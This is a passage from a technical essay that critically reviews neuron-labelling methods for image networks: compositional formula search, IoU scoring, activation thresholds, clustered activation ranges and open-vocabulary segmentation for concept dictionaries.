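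$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $|C|$ is now the number of candidates and $m$ is the number of examples in which the unit fires or the concept is present.

At 95% confidence, going from 1,198 candidates to 15 billion widens the margin by a factor of only 1.6, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. About two and a half times as many examples would bring it back to its original width. But the scores are so small that the margin has to be small too. Guaranteeing that every IoU is within 0.01 of its true value takes about 54,000 examples for single concepts and 136,000 for formulas, and Makinwa and colleagues had 22,210 pictures. Counting pixels would give a much larger number, but neighbouring pixels aren't independent examples.

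This is a worst-case guarantee, and Yan and colleagues point out that it doesn't use relations between concepts. Thousands of formulas differ only in their last word, so the real error is probably much smaller. The calculation shows that we can't rule out overfitting just because the dataset is large, but it doesn't show that formulas do overfit.

### Measures that do not reward length

Makinwa and colleagues object to scoring formulas with the same number that the search maximises. They propose detection accuracy instead. To compute it, take every picture that contains the label and find the share in which the unit's mask overlaps with the label at all:

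$$\mathrm{DetAcc}=\frac{\text{pictures where the mask touches the label}}{\text{pictures that contain the label}}$$

By this measure, longer formulas lose their automatic advantage:

| Network | Units | Higher IoU with a formula | Higher detection accuracy with a single label | Higher detection accuracy with a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 56% | 43% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 38% | 61% |
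| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 54% | 45% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 56% | 43% |

A formula's length also affects its detection accuracy. If two concepts never appear in the same picture, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of their separate accuracies, weighted by the number of pictures. Joining concepts with OR can therefore beat the better one only if they share pictures. The measure also doesn't count how often the unit fires in pictures without the label. Labels that fill the whole picture have an advantage because the unit can fire anywhere in it, and many of the best single labels are scenes, which fill the picture.

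Detection accuracy is also unreliable for rare labels. It is a form of recall, the share of true cases that a detector finds. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that occurs in one in a thousand examples, estimates of recall were much further off than estimates of IoU. Makinwa and colleagues dropped the twelve concepts with fewer than five samples, but with five samples, a single picture still changes the result by 20 percentage points.

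Makinwa and colleagues also used detection accuracy to decide how long a formula should be. The search still ranks formulas by IoU, but it stops when adding another concept no longer improves detection accuracy. With this rule, 245 of the 512 units in ResNet-18 keep a single concept. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged that for 179 of them, the single word already expressed what the longer formula did. If they are right, about a third of the layer already had an adequate word in the dictionary, and the extra concepts raised the IoU without adding information. For the other 66, longer formulas just did not improve detection accuracy.

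Their evidence that these lengths suit the units is weaker. Across units, they correlated detection accuracy with how well the network classifies the pictures where the unit fires and the label is present. The correlation was 0.53 with the stopping rule, 0.49 with formulas fixed at three concepts, and 0.58 with single labels, so this evidence favors adding no concepts. When they also used detection accuracy to choose among the candidate formulas, 438 units kept one concept and the correlation fell to 0.36. They concluded that the measure is more useful for evaluating explanations than for generating them.

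Later work changed the definition. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, use "detection accuracy" for the share of the label's pixels that lie in the mask, and call the older, picture-by-picture measure "sample coverage". They also warn that a longer formula can raise IoU artificially. Their averages show why the definition matters:

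| Measure | ResNet-18, one concept | ResNet-18, three concepts | AlexNet, one concept | AlexNet, three concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sample coverage (pictures) | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Detection accuracy (pixels) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Share of the mask that the label covers | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

For ResNet-18, formulas look worse when one counts pictures but better when one counts pixels. The AlexNet column is also hard to reconcile with the earlier result that 61% of AlexNet's units do better with a formula when one counts pictures. Both results can be true only if the remaining units lost much more than the 61% gained, or if the 50 units in the later sample were unusual.

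AlexNet's pixel figures look impossible at first, because the mean IoU rises while both of its ingredients fall. Write $P$ for the share of the label inside the mask and $R$ for the share of the mask inside the label. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}}=\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}-1$$

A label scores badly if either $P$ or $R$ is small. Suppose one unit's best concept is far too large for its mask ($P=0.04$, $R=0.25$) and another unit's is far too small ($P=0.25$, $R=0.04$). Both have an IoU of 0.036. If formulas bring both units to $P=R=0.12$, average $P$ and average $R$ both fall from 0.145 to 0.12, but each unit's IoU rises to 0.064. So a formula can score higher partly because its size is closer to the mask's. The dataset fixes the size of a single concept, while a formula can be made larger or smaller to balance $P$ and $R$. This adjustment needs no new concept and may account for a good part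 of the gain.

Longer formulas don't necessarily score higher under a measure based on ranking. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) score a formula by its AUC, the probability that a random picture with the label activates the unit more than a random picture without it. They tested 50 units in each of four networks with formulas of one to five concepts. With no restriction on the labels, a single ImageNet class usually had the highest AUC. This makes sense because the AUC of two separate classes joined by OR is close to an average of their individual AUCs.

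Longer formulas raised the AUC only when Bykov and colleagues required a label to cover a minimum share of the pictures. Each class has 50 of the 50,000 pictures, or 0.1%, so a minimum of 0.2% excludes all individual classes and leaves only broader categories and combinations. One ResNet-18 unit got the label "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which covers 0.3% of the pictures, with an AUC of 0.96. A broader formula about motor vehicles and public transport covered 1.6% and scored 0.82. Whether a longer or shorter description scores higher therefore depends on the measure and on how much of the dataset a label must cover, as well as on whether the unit needs a formula.

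### Separating better fit from greater length

Statisticians have standard ways to correct for a flexible description. They penalize its length, score it on fresh data, or check how well it fits data with no real pattern. No published study appears to have applied any of these to logical formulas for units and reported how much of the gain in score remains.

A length penalty can be set by counting the bits needed to send the activation mask to someone who already has the labelled pictures. A good formula shortens this message because the receiver knows where to expect activations. But each added concept also lengthens the formula, since naming one of 1,198 concepts and one of three operators takes $\log_2(3\times 1198)$, or about 12 bits. A new concept should therefore stay only if it saves more than 12 bits in the rest of the message.

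The result depends on whether each pixel or each picture counts as one observation. If a unit fires on 6% of a concept's pixels instead of the usual 0.5%, including the concept saves about 0.14 bits per pixel, so fewer than 90 pixels are enough to offset the bits needed to add it to the formula. This is too lenient, because a single value in a 14-by-14 activation map covers about 256 pixels of a picture 224 pixels wide. It is much stricter to count each picture once. If the unit fires by chance on the rare object in one of its five pictures, adding the object saves about 4 bits, and firing in two saves about 10, so the object stays out of the formula unless the unit fires on it in at least three.

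A length penalty removes terms that raise the score by chance, but it keeps terms that are merely associated with each other. "Fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring" would remain if the unit reliably fires on all three, and it would receive the same penalty as three closely related words.

Using separate data to choose and score formulas would remove the guarantee that a longer formula scores at least as high as a shorter one. A researcher could search for the best formula of each length on half of the pictures and compute its IoU on the other half. If the search added a tenth concept because of four unusual pictures, the IoU on the second half would stay flat or drop. The length at which that happens would show how many concepts the data can support.

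Even single-concept labels seem to depend on the pictures used. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, labelled the same units with ADE20K and with Pascal, another collection of annotated photographs. One unit was labelled "bed" with both, but its IoU was 0.151 with ADE20K and 0.075 with Pascal. Another changed from "pool table" (0.135) to "airplane" (0.079), and a third from "bookcase" to "bus". But the two collections also have different vocabularies, so a label can change just because the old word isn't available. Splitting one collection in half would avoid that problem.

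Yan and colleagues keep the vocabulary fixed and resample the pictures. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, and label the unit again. They do this 100 times to see which labels recur. They tested this on methods that assign single concepts. Applying it to formulas would show how consistently each word appears, but it can't replace a test on new pictures because every resample draws on the original dataset.

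The most direct control is to shuffle a unit's activation maps randomly across pictures, keeping each map whole, and rerun the entire search at every formula length. This removes only the link between activations and content. The masks keep their total size and their patchy shape, which matters because patchiness makes chance matches with rare concepts possible. Any rise in score from one concept to ten is then due to length alone, and one can subtract it from the rise for the real unit.

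Apart from luck, the best a formula can do on shuffled maps is to cover every pixel, which gives an IoU of 0.005. This fits the finding by La Rosa and colleagues that in untrained networks the search settles on default labels, often unions of colours. Few shuffled units should therefore reach 0.04, so pure chance is unlikely to explain most units that cross the cut-off. It is harder to predict how much chance adds to the scores of real units, where the search starts from a concept that does fit. One could estimate this by keeping the best single concept and shuffling only the activations that it leaves unmatched.

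Shuffling would also give a fairer test of significance. Bykov and colleagues report a p-value for each label, using a standard test of whether activations differ between pictures with and without the label. That test assumes the label was chosen in advance, but the search picked it as the best of many. They had 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, so even for a unit with no connection to any of them, about seven single labels would reach p < 0.005 by chance. With three-concept formulas, there are about 29 billion candidates. A shuffled search tries the same candidates as the real one, so its best score benefits equally from having so many to choose from.

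## How the activation threshold decides which units look unexplained

Keeping only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations can leave the unit below the 0.04 cut-off even when the dictionary has the right word for it.

### A limit set by size

A mask $M$ and a concept $L$ can't share more pixels than the smaller of them has, and together they can't cover fewer pixels than the larger one has. Therefore

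$$\mathrm{IoU}(M,L)\le\frac{\min(|M|,|L|)}{\max(|M|,|L|)}$$

A mask that covers 0.5% of all pixels can score at most 0.1 with a concept that covers 5% of them. It can't score above 0.04 with a concept that covers more than 12.5% or less than 0.02%.

Suppose that sky fills 20% of a dataset and that a unit fires only on sky. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of the dataset and lies entirely inside the sky, but the IoU is only 0.5/20, or 0.025. The unit therefore counts as unexplained, and adding words to the dictionary wouldn't change that.

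Activation coverage, the share of the mask that lies inside the label, would give this unit a perfect score:

$$\mathrm{ActCov}(M,L)=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M|}$$

A label that covered every pixel would get a perfect score for activation coverage on any unit. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), a thesis on these techniques, notes that searching for the highest activation coverage produces labels that are unions of colours, because colours are the most frequent concepts and cover large areas.

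The other remedy is to lower the threshold, which makes the mask bigger and raises the limit on IoU for large concepts. But a bigger mask also overlaps more with unrelated labels. If the mask covers a share $m$ of the pixels, an unrelated label covers a share $l$, and they overlap only by chance, the expected IoU is about $ml/(m+l-ml)$.

| Share of pixels in the mask | Highest possible IoU with a concept covering 20% | Chance IoU with an unrelated label covering 50% |
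|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.23 |

With the standard mask, an unrelated label scores far below the 0.04 cut-off. When the mask covers a tenth of the pixels, the same label easily exceeds 0.04, so the cut-off no longer separates explained units from unexplained ones.

La Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of the threshold on 100 units of a ResNet-18 by widening the activation range in steps, from the top 0.5% to the top 50%. As the range widened, the share of colour labels grew and the share of object labels shrank. They argue that larger masks can't explain this shift, since the average patch of colour is about as large as the average object. This argument is weak, because IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset and colours appear in nearly every picture. Their better argument is that equally large ranges from the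 top and the bottom of a unit's activations produced different mixes of labels, so the level of activation matters as well as the size of the mask.

### Five ranges in place of one threshold

Clustered Compositional Explanations, which La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each unit a separate label for each of several activation ranges. It uses the k-means algorithm to sort all of the unit's non-zero activations into five groups of similar values. The lowest and highest values in each group set the ends of a range. The mask for that range contains the pixels whose activation falls between the two ends, so it leaves out stronger activations as well as weaker ones. The method then searches for the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps with each mask.

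Five plain beam searches would take about five hours per unit. La Rosa and colleagues save time by using upper bounds on IoU, as the optimal search does, but they estimate the bounds from simple shapes, such as the smallest box around a concept. For one mask, the average number of formulas that need an exact score falls from 39,656 to 129, and the search takes less than two minutes.

They chose k-means over equal slices because a fixed slice might split the activations that belong to one concept. K-means can also split a concept. If a unit fires strongly on the middle of a car and weakly on its edges, the car's pixels end up in different masks, and "car" scores lower in each. More groups make such splits more likely, which may be why the mean IoU drops from 0.15 with five groups to 0.09 with ten and 0.07 with fifteen. The extra groups also mostly get the same labels as neighbouring groups.

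Averaged over the five ranges, the mean IoU for ResNet-18 is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for single labels and 0.08 for formulas at the standard threshold. This looks like a large improvement until one separates the ranges:

| Activations | ResNet-18: IoU | ResNet-18: activation coverage | ResNet-18: default labels | DenseNet-161: IoU | DenseNet-161: default labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% | 0.14 | 5% |
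| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% | 0.26 | 60% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.26 | 95% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.20 | 30% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.11 | 5% |

The ResNet-18 average is high mainly because of the two lowest ranges. Range 5, which contains the activations that the standard mask uses and some weaker ones, scores 0.09, only slightly more than the 0.08 that formulas already reached.

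La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, found the same pattern over all 512 units of a ResNet-18. With human-drawn outlines of the concepts, the mean IoU was 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest. The scores in the lowest range also varied little across units, with a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with 0.044 in the highest. If the units were detecting 512 different things in the lowest range, one would expect their scores to vary more.

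### High scores without a concept

In the lowest range, many labels are unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or mix colours with something general, as in "black OR blue OR sky", and the same few labels recur across units. La Rosa and colleagues also found these default labels in untrained networks, which have random weights and have not learned any concepts. In those networks, labels of this kind appeared in every range.

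The formula for chance overlap explains why these labels score highest. The expected IoU between a mask of a given size and an unrelated label rises with the label's size, so the search picks the largest label it can build. Colours never overlap, so joining three common ones with OR covers much of the dataset.

The default label changes with the concept dictionary. In the 2025 experiments, La Rosa and Gilpin found that the search in the lowest activation range defaulted to "building" when people had outlined the concepts and to "person" when a model had outlined them.

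In the trained ResNet-18, 93% of the lowest activation ranges and 37% of the second-lowest had default labels, while none of the highest did. The lowest range has the best mean IoU but the least informative labels, so a high IoU can indicate the absence of a concept.

DenseNet-161 is a useful check on this because the layer studied can have negative activations. In ResNet-18, ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so the values closest to zero fall in the lowest range. In DenseNet-161, they fall in the middle, in range 3, which also has the most default labels (95%) and the highest IoU scores. The default labels and IoU scores therefore depend on how close the activations are to zero, whatever the range's position in the order.

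The lowest range in ResNet-18 could even get its score entirely by chance. Its labels cover 54% of the mask, and the mask covers 34% of the labels' pixels. If labels and masks were unrelated, these figures would be the shares of the dataset's pixels that the labels and the masks cover. A label covering 54% of all pixels and a random mask covering 34% would have an IoU of 0.26, almost the same as the observed 0.27. Whether chance explains the score depends on how many pixels the range contains, and the same is true of the middle ranges.

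One possible correction is a variant of IoU that La Rosa and colleagues credit to Harth. For a picture $x$ with $n$ pixels, it replaces the number of shared pixels with

$$|M(x)\cap L(x)|-r\,\frac{|M(x)|\,|L(x)|}{n}$$

where $r$ controls how strongly to penalise chance overlap. With $r=1$, an unrelated label scores about zero however large it is. But a label for a whole scene also scores exactly zero, because it fills the picture and the mask can't avoid it. This correction would remove many default labels, at the price of missing units that really do detect scenes.

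Default labels also affect which units should count as unexplained. In their work on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin say a unit has no clear alignment if it scores below 0.04 or if its label is a default. A count based only on the cut-off would include units with default labels among the explained. Finding how many units the standard threshold wrongly leaves unexplained would require counting those that fail at the top 0.5% but have a label in another range that beats both the default and chance. Averages over units, like those in the table, can't give this number.

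### Whether the lower ranges matter

There would be little reason to label lower activations if networks used only the highest ones. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether they do by masking one range of activations at a time in the last layer and counting how often the predicted class changed. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of predictions, masking any one of ranges 2 to 5 changed between 11.6% and 13.8%, and masking the lowest range changed 9.7%. The lowest activations therefore still affect the output, even though most of their labels are defaults, and a unit can help the network by activating only weakly when its concept is absent.

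Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. On average, the 100 pictures that activate a unit most accounted for 1.5% of the total change, and the top tenth of pictures for 31%. The total adds up absolute changes, so it includes thousands of tiny disturbances along with the useful changes. The result shows that most of a unit's effect lies outside its highest activations, but not that a concept is responsible for that part of the effect.

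Some examples suggest that a unit can respond to different concepts at different activation levels. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit that responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The standard mask would capture mainly the snow. Dog sleds might connect the two, so the unit may be less mixed than it looks. Another of their units responds to different kinds of bird at different levels. Oikarinen and Weng prefer to drop the threshold and predict the activation itself as a weighted sum of concepts, since turning activations into a yes-or-no mask loses information.

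*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) provides similar evidence from language models by measuring how strongly neurons in Llama respond to different concepts in news articles. Activations for different concepts overlap little in the neurons most relevant to the task and overlap most in the least relevant ones. Separate ranges would therefore be informative for the most relevant neurons but much less so for the least relevant.

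La Rosa and colleagues report that, in image networks, lower activations tend to match general things such as buildings, while higher ones match smaller and more specific objects, a pattern they call progressive specialisation. They also observe that the lower activations often surround the object that the higher ones match. Enlarging a coarse activation map could produce this pattern without any specialisation, because interpolating between a strongly active cell and a weak neighbour creates a ring of intermediate values around each peak. If a unit detects windows, the ring will often fall on the wall, and the middle range may get the label "building". Comparing the ranges on the original grid, before enlargement, would help separate the two explanations.

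### More ranges make more units look polysemantic

Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 random units using the labels from all five activation ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic. Unit 368, for example, responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The remaining 15% or so respond to related concepts in every range. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective and the numbers only indicative.

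Much of the jump from 31% to 85% could also come from the counting rule, which gives each unit several chances to count as polysemantic, even if no single range were more mixed than the top one. According to the thesis, a unit is polysemantic if at least one of its ranges has a label made of unrelated concepts, and default labels don't count. Suppose that each label had a 31% chance of being mixed in this way, independently of the others. With five labels per unit, 84% of units would have at least one mixed label. Leaving out the default labels reduces this to about 75%, since a ResNet-18 unit then has fewer than four labels on average.

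The labels in different ranges may also be unrelated because the search found nothing better in some of them. The search can combine up to three concepts, and its score rewards joining them with OR, so a range with only a weak pattern can still get three unrelated words. To measure how often this happens, judges could do the same inspection on a mix of real ranges and ranges whose activation maps had been shuffled across pictures, without knowing which were which.

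## Replacing the fixed list with open-vocabulary image segmentation

To add a concept to a concept dictionary, someone has to outline every instance of it in the probing dataset. This is slow and expensive, so researchers keep recombining the words in Broden and ADE20K. In November 2025, La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the annotators with a model that outlines whatever a user names. They kept the usual formula search and limited formulas to three concepts, so higher scores can't come from longer formulas.

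### Outlines for any word

The user writes a list of concepts, and a segmentation model assigns each pixel in every image one concept from the list. The pixels labeled "lamp" form the mask for that concept. Beam search then looks for the best formula in each of the five activation ranges that La Rosa and colleagues introduced.

La Rosa and Gilpin mainly use CAT-Seg, a segmentation model built on CLIP. CAT-Seg compares CLIP's features for each position in a picture with its features for each concept on the list, which produces a rough similarity map for every concept. One stage then refines these maps by comparing neighbouring positions, another compares the concepts with each other, and a decoder enlarges the result to the size of the picture (*Lost in Translation?*, 2025). *CAT-Seg* (2023) also retrained CLIP's encoders for this task, because CLIP had learned to match texts with whole pictures.

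A user can add any word to the vocabulary, but the method doesn't try every word. The model has to hold a score for each concept at each pixel in memory, which rules out a list like the 10,000 most common English words, so someone still has to think of the right concept.

CAT-Seg gives every pixel a word from the list, even when none fits. If the list has "dog" but not "cat", a cat's pixels may be labelled "dog". Human annotators would leave the cat unlabelled, so a unit that detects cats would score badly on every concept. With CAT-Seg's outlines, a segmentation error could give the same unit a good score for "dog" and remove it from the unexplained set. La Rosa and Gilpin found a similar error, with vertical tanks outlined as arcade machines. Adding "background" or "other" to the list can help, but only if the segmentation model learned to use such words in training.

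A list with both "animal" and "cat" causes a different problem, since each pixel of a cat can have only one of the two labels. La Rosa and Gilpin therefore let the user write several lists, one for each level of detail, and the model labels every picture once per list. Masks from the same list never overlap, so "A AND B" is always empty and "A AND NOT B" is the same as "A". With a single list, the search can use only OR, joining up to three words.

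### The same words with different outlines

La Rosa and Gilpin first tested whether the model's outlines were good enough. They labelled the 512 ResNet-18 units using the same ADE20K pictures and the same 150 concepts with human outlines and with CAT-Seg's. They also tested a closed segmenter, Mask2Former, which can only use the concepts in COCO, the photograph collection on which it was trained. They repeated the comparison on other datasets with 50 random units each. These are the mean IoU scores in the highest activation range:

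| Pictures and concept list | Human outlines | Closed segmenter | CAT-Seg |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, 150 concepts | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 |
| ADE20K, 847 concepts | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.084 | 0.051 |

In the first row, CAT-Seg's outlines raise the score from 0.070 to 0.079 without adding a word. In the lower ranges, the difference between human and CAT-Seg outlines is small. (The paper's main table repeats CAT-Seg's results for the second range in the row for the third. The appendix has what appear to be the right figures, with an IoU of 0.105 instead of 0.130.)

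It isn't clear why a model's outlines would fit the units better than people's. With CAT-Seg's outlines, the labels cover more of the activation mask (21% instead of 18%), while the share of the label's pixels inside the mask hardly changes. Perhaps CAT-Seg fills in areas that annotators left blank. It may also confuse the same things as the ResNet-18, in which case their shared mistakes would count as a better explanation. With four other open-vocabulary segmenters, the score ranges from 0.064 to 0.082. If the vocabulary and the segmenter both changed, a gain of 0.01 would therefore be weak evidence that the new vocabulary is better.

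Pascal VOC names only about twenty kinds of object, and CAT-Seg does much worse on it than the human outlines. The share of the label's pixels inside the activation mask falls from 11% to 6%, as would be expected if CAT-Seg had to label walls and fields as some listed object. But in the lowest activation range, where labels that cover large areas tend to score best, CAT-Seg scores more than twice as high as the human outlines (0.189 against 0.077). Forced labels can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the size of the activation mask.

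### More words for the same pictures

The second row of the table comes closest to testing vocabulary alone. It uses an extended version of ADE20K with 847 concepts, also outlined by people. With human outlines, going from 150 to 847 concepts raises the mean score from 0.070 to 0.098. Part of this rise may come from the 50 units in the second test being easier to label than the full 512. The closed segmenter's vocabulary stays the same, so its rise of 0.006 gives a rough correction, which leaves a gain of about 0.022 for the larger list. For comparison, going from one concept to three at the standard threshold raised the ResNet-18 mean by 0.03.

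The way the score rises is also consistent with the fixed list lacking specific enough words. The share of the label's pixels inside the activation mask rises from 14% to 24%, while the share of the mask that the label covers barely changes, as would happen with more specific labels. The scores also vary more between units (the standard deviation rises from 0.044 to 0.076), so a minority of units may have gained a lot and the rest very little.

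However, a larger list also makes chance matches more likely. 150 concepts that never overlap can form about 560,000 different unions of up to three, while 847 can form about 101 million. In the four lower ranges, the scores with human outlines change by no more than 0.001, so a longer list doesn't raise every score. This is only a partial control, because chance matches with small, rare objects matter most in the highest range. The sample is also small, and with 50 units the mean of 0.098 has a standard error of about 0.011. I still think this is better evidence that the dictionary is incomplete than anything from formulas, because the formula length and the source of the outlines both stay the same.

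### Units that detect birds

La Rosa and Gilpin designed the method for networks that deal with subjects no annotated dataset covers well. Their example is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 units in its last layer that identifies bird species. They built a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts, including combinations such as "blue bird's wing", from the bird dataset's annotation categories, but didn't use the annotations themselves. They also added the ADE20K concepts to cover units that respond to water and other backgrounds.

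| Source of outlines (highest range) | Pictures | IoU | Share of the activation mask that the label covers | Share of the label inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | ADE20K | 0.052 | 14% | 10% |
| Closed segmenter | birds | 0.029 | 67% | 3% |
| OpenSeed, open vocabulary | birds | 0.042 | 17% | 6% |
| CAT-Seg, open vocabulary | birds | 0.077 | 19% | 13% |

The first row's score comes from different pictures, so it isn't comparable with the rest. It mostly shows how a bird network's units react to unfamiliar photographs of rooms and streets. The best-matched concepts include "pool table" (IoU 0.328) and "car" (0.22). We learn little from these labels about how the network recognises birds.

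The closed segmenter can label birds but not their species or parts. Its labels cover two-thirds of the activation mask, but only 3% of their pixels lie inside it, because a bird is much larger than the patch a unit responds to. CAT-Seg's labels cover far less of the mask but score higher because they are more specific. For a unit that responds to wings, "bird" is correct but too broad, so the closed vocabulary lacks the necessary detail in this case.

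La Rosa and Gilpin don't count how many units pass the 0.04 cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, their means and standard deviations imply that nearly 80% of the units fall below it with the closed segmenter and only about 6% with CAT-Seg. That would be a large drop in unexplained units, although this range may be larger than the standard mask the cut-off was meant for.

Much of the reduction may come from the segmenter, though. OpenSeed is a fairer comparison with the closed segmenter because both were trained on COCO and have the same type of image-processing backbone. The score rises from 0.029 to 0.042 with OpenSeed, about a quarter of the gain with CAT-Seg. OpenSeed may be bad at outlining wings and bills, in which case this comparison understates the value of the new words. But La Rosa and Gilpin refined the bird list over several rounds while using CAT-Seg, which would favour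 it.

### How people rated the labels

La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to judge labels for the highest activation range, and excluded three who finished too quickly. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), participants rated how many of a label's concepts appeared in the unit's active regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision) and would help with the network's task (relevance).

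| Network and outlines | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, closed segmenter | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, CAT-Seg | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human (ADE20K pictures) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, closed segmenter | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, CAT-Seg | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

The most striking result, a relevance score of 4.30, is little evidence that the labels are right. A list of bird species and body parts will produce labels that seem useful for identifying birds, even if the search attaches them to the wrong units. Alignment measures correctness more directly, and the closed segmenter scored higher on it, with 3.83 against 3.32. La Rosa and Gilpin argue that this comparison is unfair to CAT-Seg because people hesitate to mark down "bird" when every picture shows one. CAT-Seg's labels also often have only one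 concept, so raters had to choose between "all" and "none".

Each network had 60 questions, each about a different unit, divided among three methods and three scores, so each average in the table seems to depend on only about seven units. No participant compared the methods on the same unit.

### When two sets of outlines give different labels

Many neuron labels change when CAT-Seg outlines replace human ones, even with the same 150 words and pictures. In the highest activation range, the two sets of labels share only 56% of their concepts, compared with 82–91% in the three lowest ranges. The search errors that La Rosa and Gilpin found in ResNet-18 are too rare to explain most of the difference.

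Some disagreements come from granularity, meaning that annotators and the model divide the same things differently. For example, one unit is labelled "cdplayer" with human outlines and "videoplayer" with CAT-Seg's, and a broader word such as "media player" might cover both. To look for such words, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones. Whenever two conflicting concepts had a reasonably specific category in common, they merged them and redrew the masks. Three rounds reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101. For the concepts that remained in conflict, they measured how often the two appear in the same pictures:

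- Granularity accounts for 12% of all concepts. WordNet could merge 4%, and the other 8% appear together in more than 75% of the pictures that activate the explanation.
- Another 17% appear together in more than half of the pictures.
- The remaining 19% rarely or never appear together.

(These add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% of concepts that the labels don't share, so the two counts must differ a little.)

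The figure for granularity is probably too high, because its examples include "traffic light" and "road", which often appear together but aren't two names for one thing. WordNet also misses some real matches, such as "cushion" and "pillow".

The 19% matter more for the question of missing concepts. When the two sets of outlines give a unit unrelated labels, it's hard to believe that either label names what the unit detects. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at such cases and found that the two labels could come from different pictures with very similar visual patterns, for which the list had no word. Mu and Andreas described the same situation with vertical rails. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute both the 17% and the 19% to the limits of the concept list, but they don't report checking each case.

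Adding words for patterns may not help, because current segmenters handle them badly. CAT-Seg and similar models put each concept into fixed phrases such as "a photo of a ...", which suit lamps and trees better than "vertical stripes". La Rosa and Gilpin tried other phrases, but both the masks and the explanations got worse. So the method can't yet test patterns, which seem to be one of the main kinds of missing concept.

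### Adding "shop" to the list

For some units, a person can guess which concept the list is missing and test it. Unit 1 of the ResNet-18 had the label "trade name, brand name, brand, marque", which is probably one ADE20K entry with its synonyms, and an IoU of 0.093. La Rosa and Gilpin looked at the pictures and thought the unit responded to shops or shop windows. ADE20K has no label for either.

They found such gaps by comparing two sets of pictures in which the unit fires. The suspect concept is present in the first set, and the rest of the formula doesn't apply in the second. If the second set shows something the suspect concept doesn't describe, the user adds a word for it. La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop", regenerated the masks with CAT-Seg, and ran the search again. The new formula included both concepts and scored above 0.093.

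La Rosa and Gilpin argue that the explanation stays faithful because the user changes only the list, and the search will discard a word that fits worse than the existing ones. This filters out useless words but can still let in words that are only associated with what the unit detects. At an IoU of 0.093, adding "shop" to the formula with OR could raise the score even if the unit were inactive on about 91% of the added pixels.

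Part of the gain could also come from changes to the old masks. CAT-Seg labels each pixel by choosing among all the words on a list, so adding a word can remove pixels from the masks for "building" or "trade name" and even change the boundary between two unrelated concepts. In practice, La Rosa and Gilpin saw little effect on the formulas. One could check this for unit 1 by scoring the old formula on the redrawn masks and comparing its score with the new formula's.

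Even so, this is better evidence of a missing concept than the vertical rails, where there was no mask to test the guess against. Here the guess could have failed, because the search could have left out "shop", but the search included it. A sign with a brand name is also a plausible substitute when the list has no word for a whole shopfront.

But this is only one unit, and La Rosa and Gilpin don't say how many others they tried to improve, how many words they tested or how often the score stayed the same. They also chose the words after looking at the failures and scored them on the same pictures. Trying enough words amounts to another search, with the same risk of fitting the quirks of the dataset. The bird list has this problem too.

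A held-out check would deal with this. The researcher would choose the new words using one half of the pictures, then compare the old and new labels on the other half. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) studies units that a separate network extracts from a language model's activations. It found a rule for 79% of random units, but only 26% passed a held-out test. These figures may not carry over to images, but they are a reason not to trust a label just because it fits the examples that suggested it.

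It would also help to look at the other 511 units. If "shop" improves the scores of many units unrelated to shops, it is a convenient extra term for the search, and its success with unit 1 means less.

### Newer segmenters and automatic refinement

*LINE* (2026) could remove some of these limits by automating the step of suggesting words, though it doesn't use this formula search. It gives a language model a list of concepts with their scores for a unit, the model suggests another, and the process repeats. One example ends with the concept "weightlifting" for a ResNet-50 unit. The model sometimes repeated a word it had already tried, and its suggestions stayed close to weightlifting rather than covering other things the unit might respond to. Refining one idea in this way could make a polysemantic unit look as if it had a single concept that the fixed list missed.

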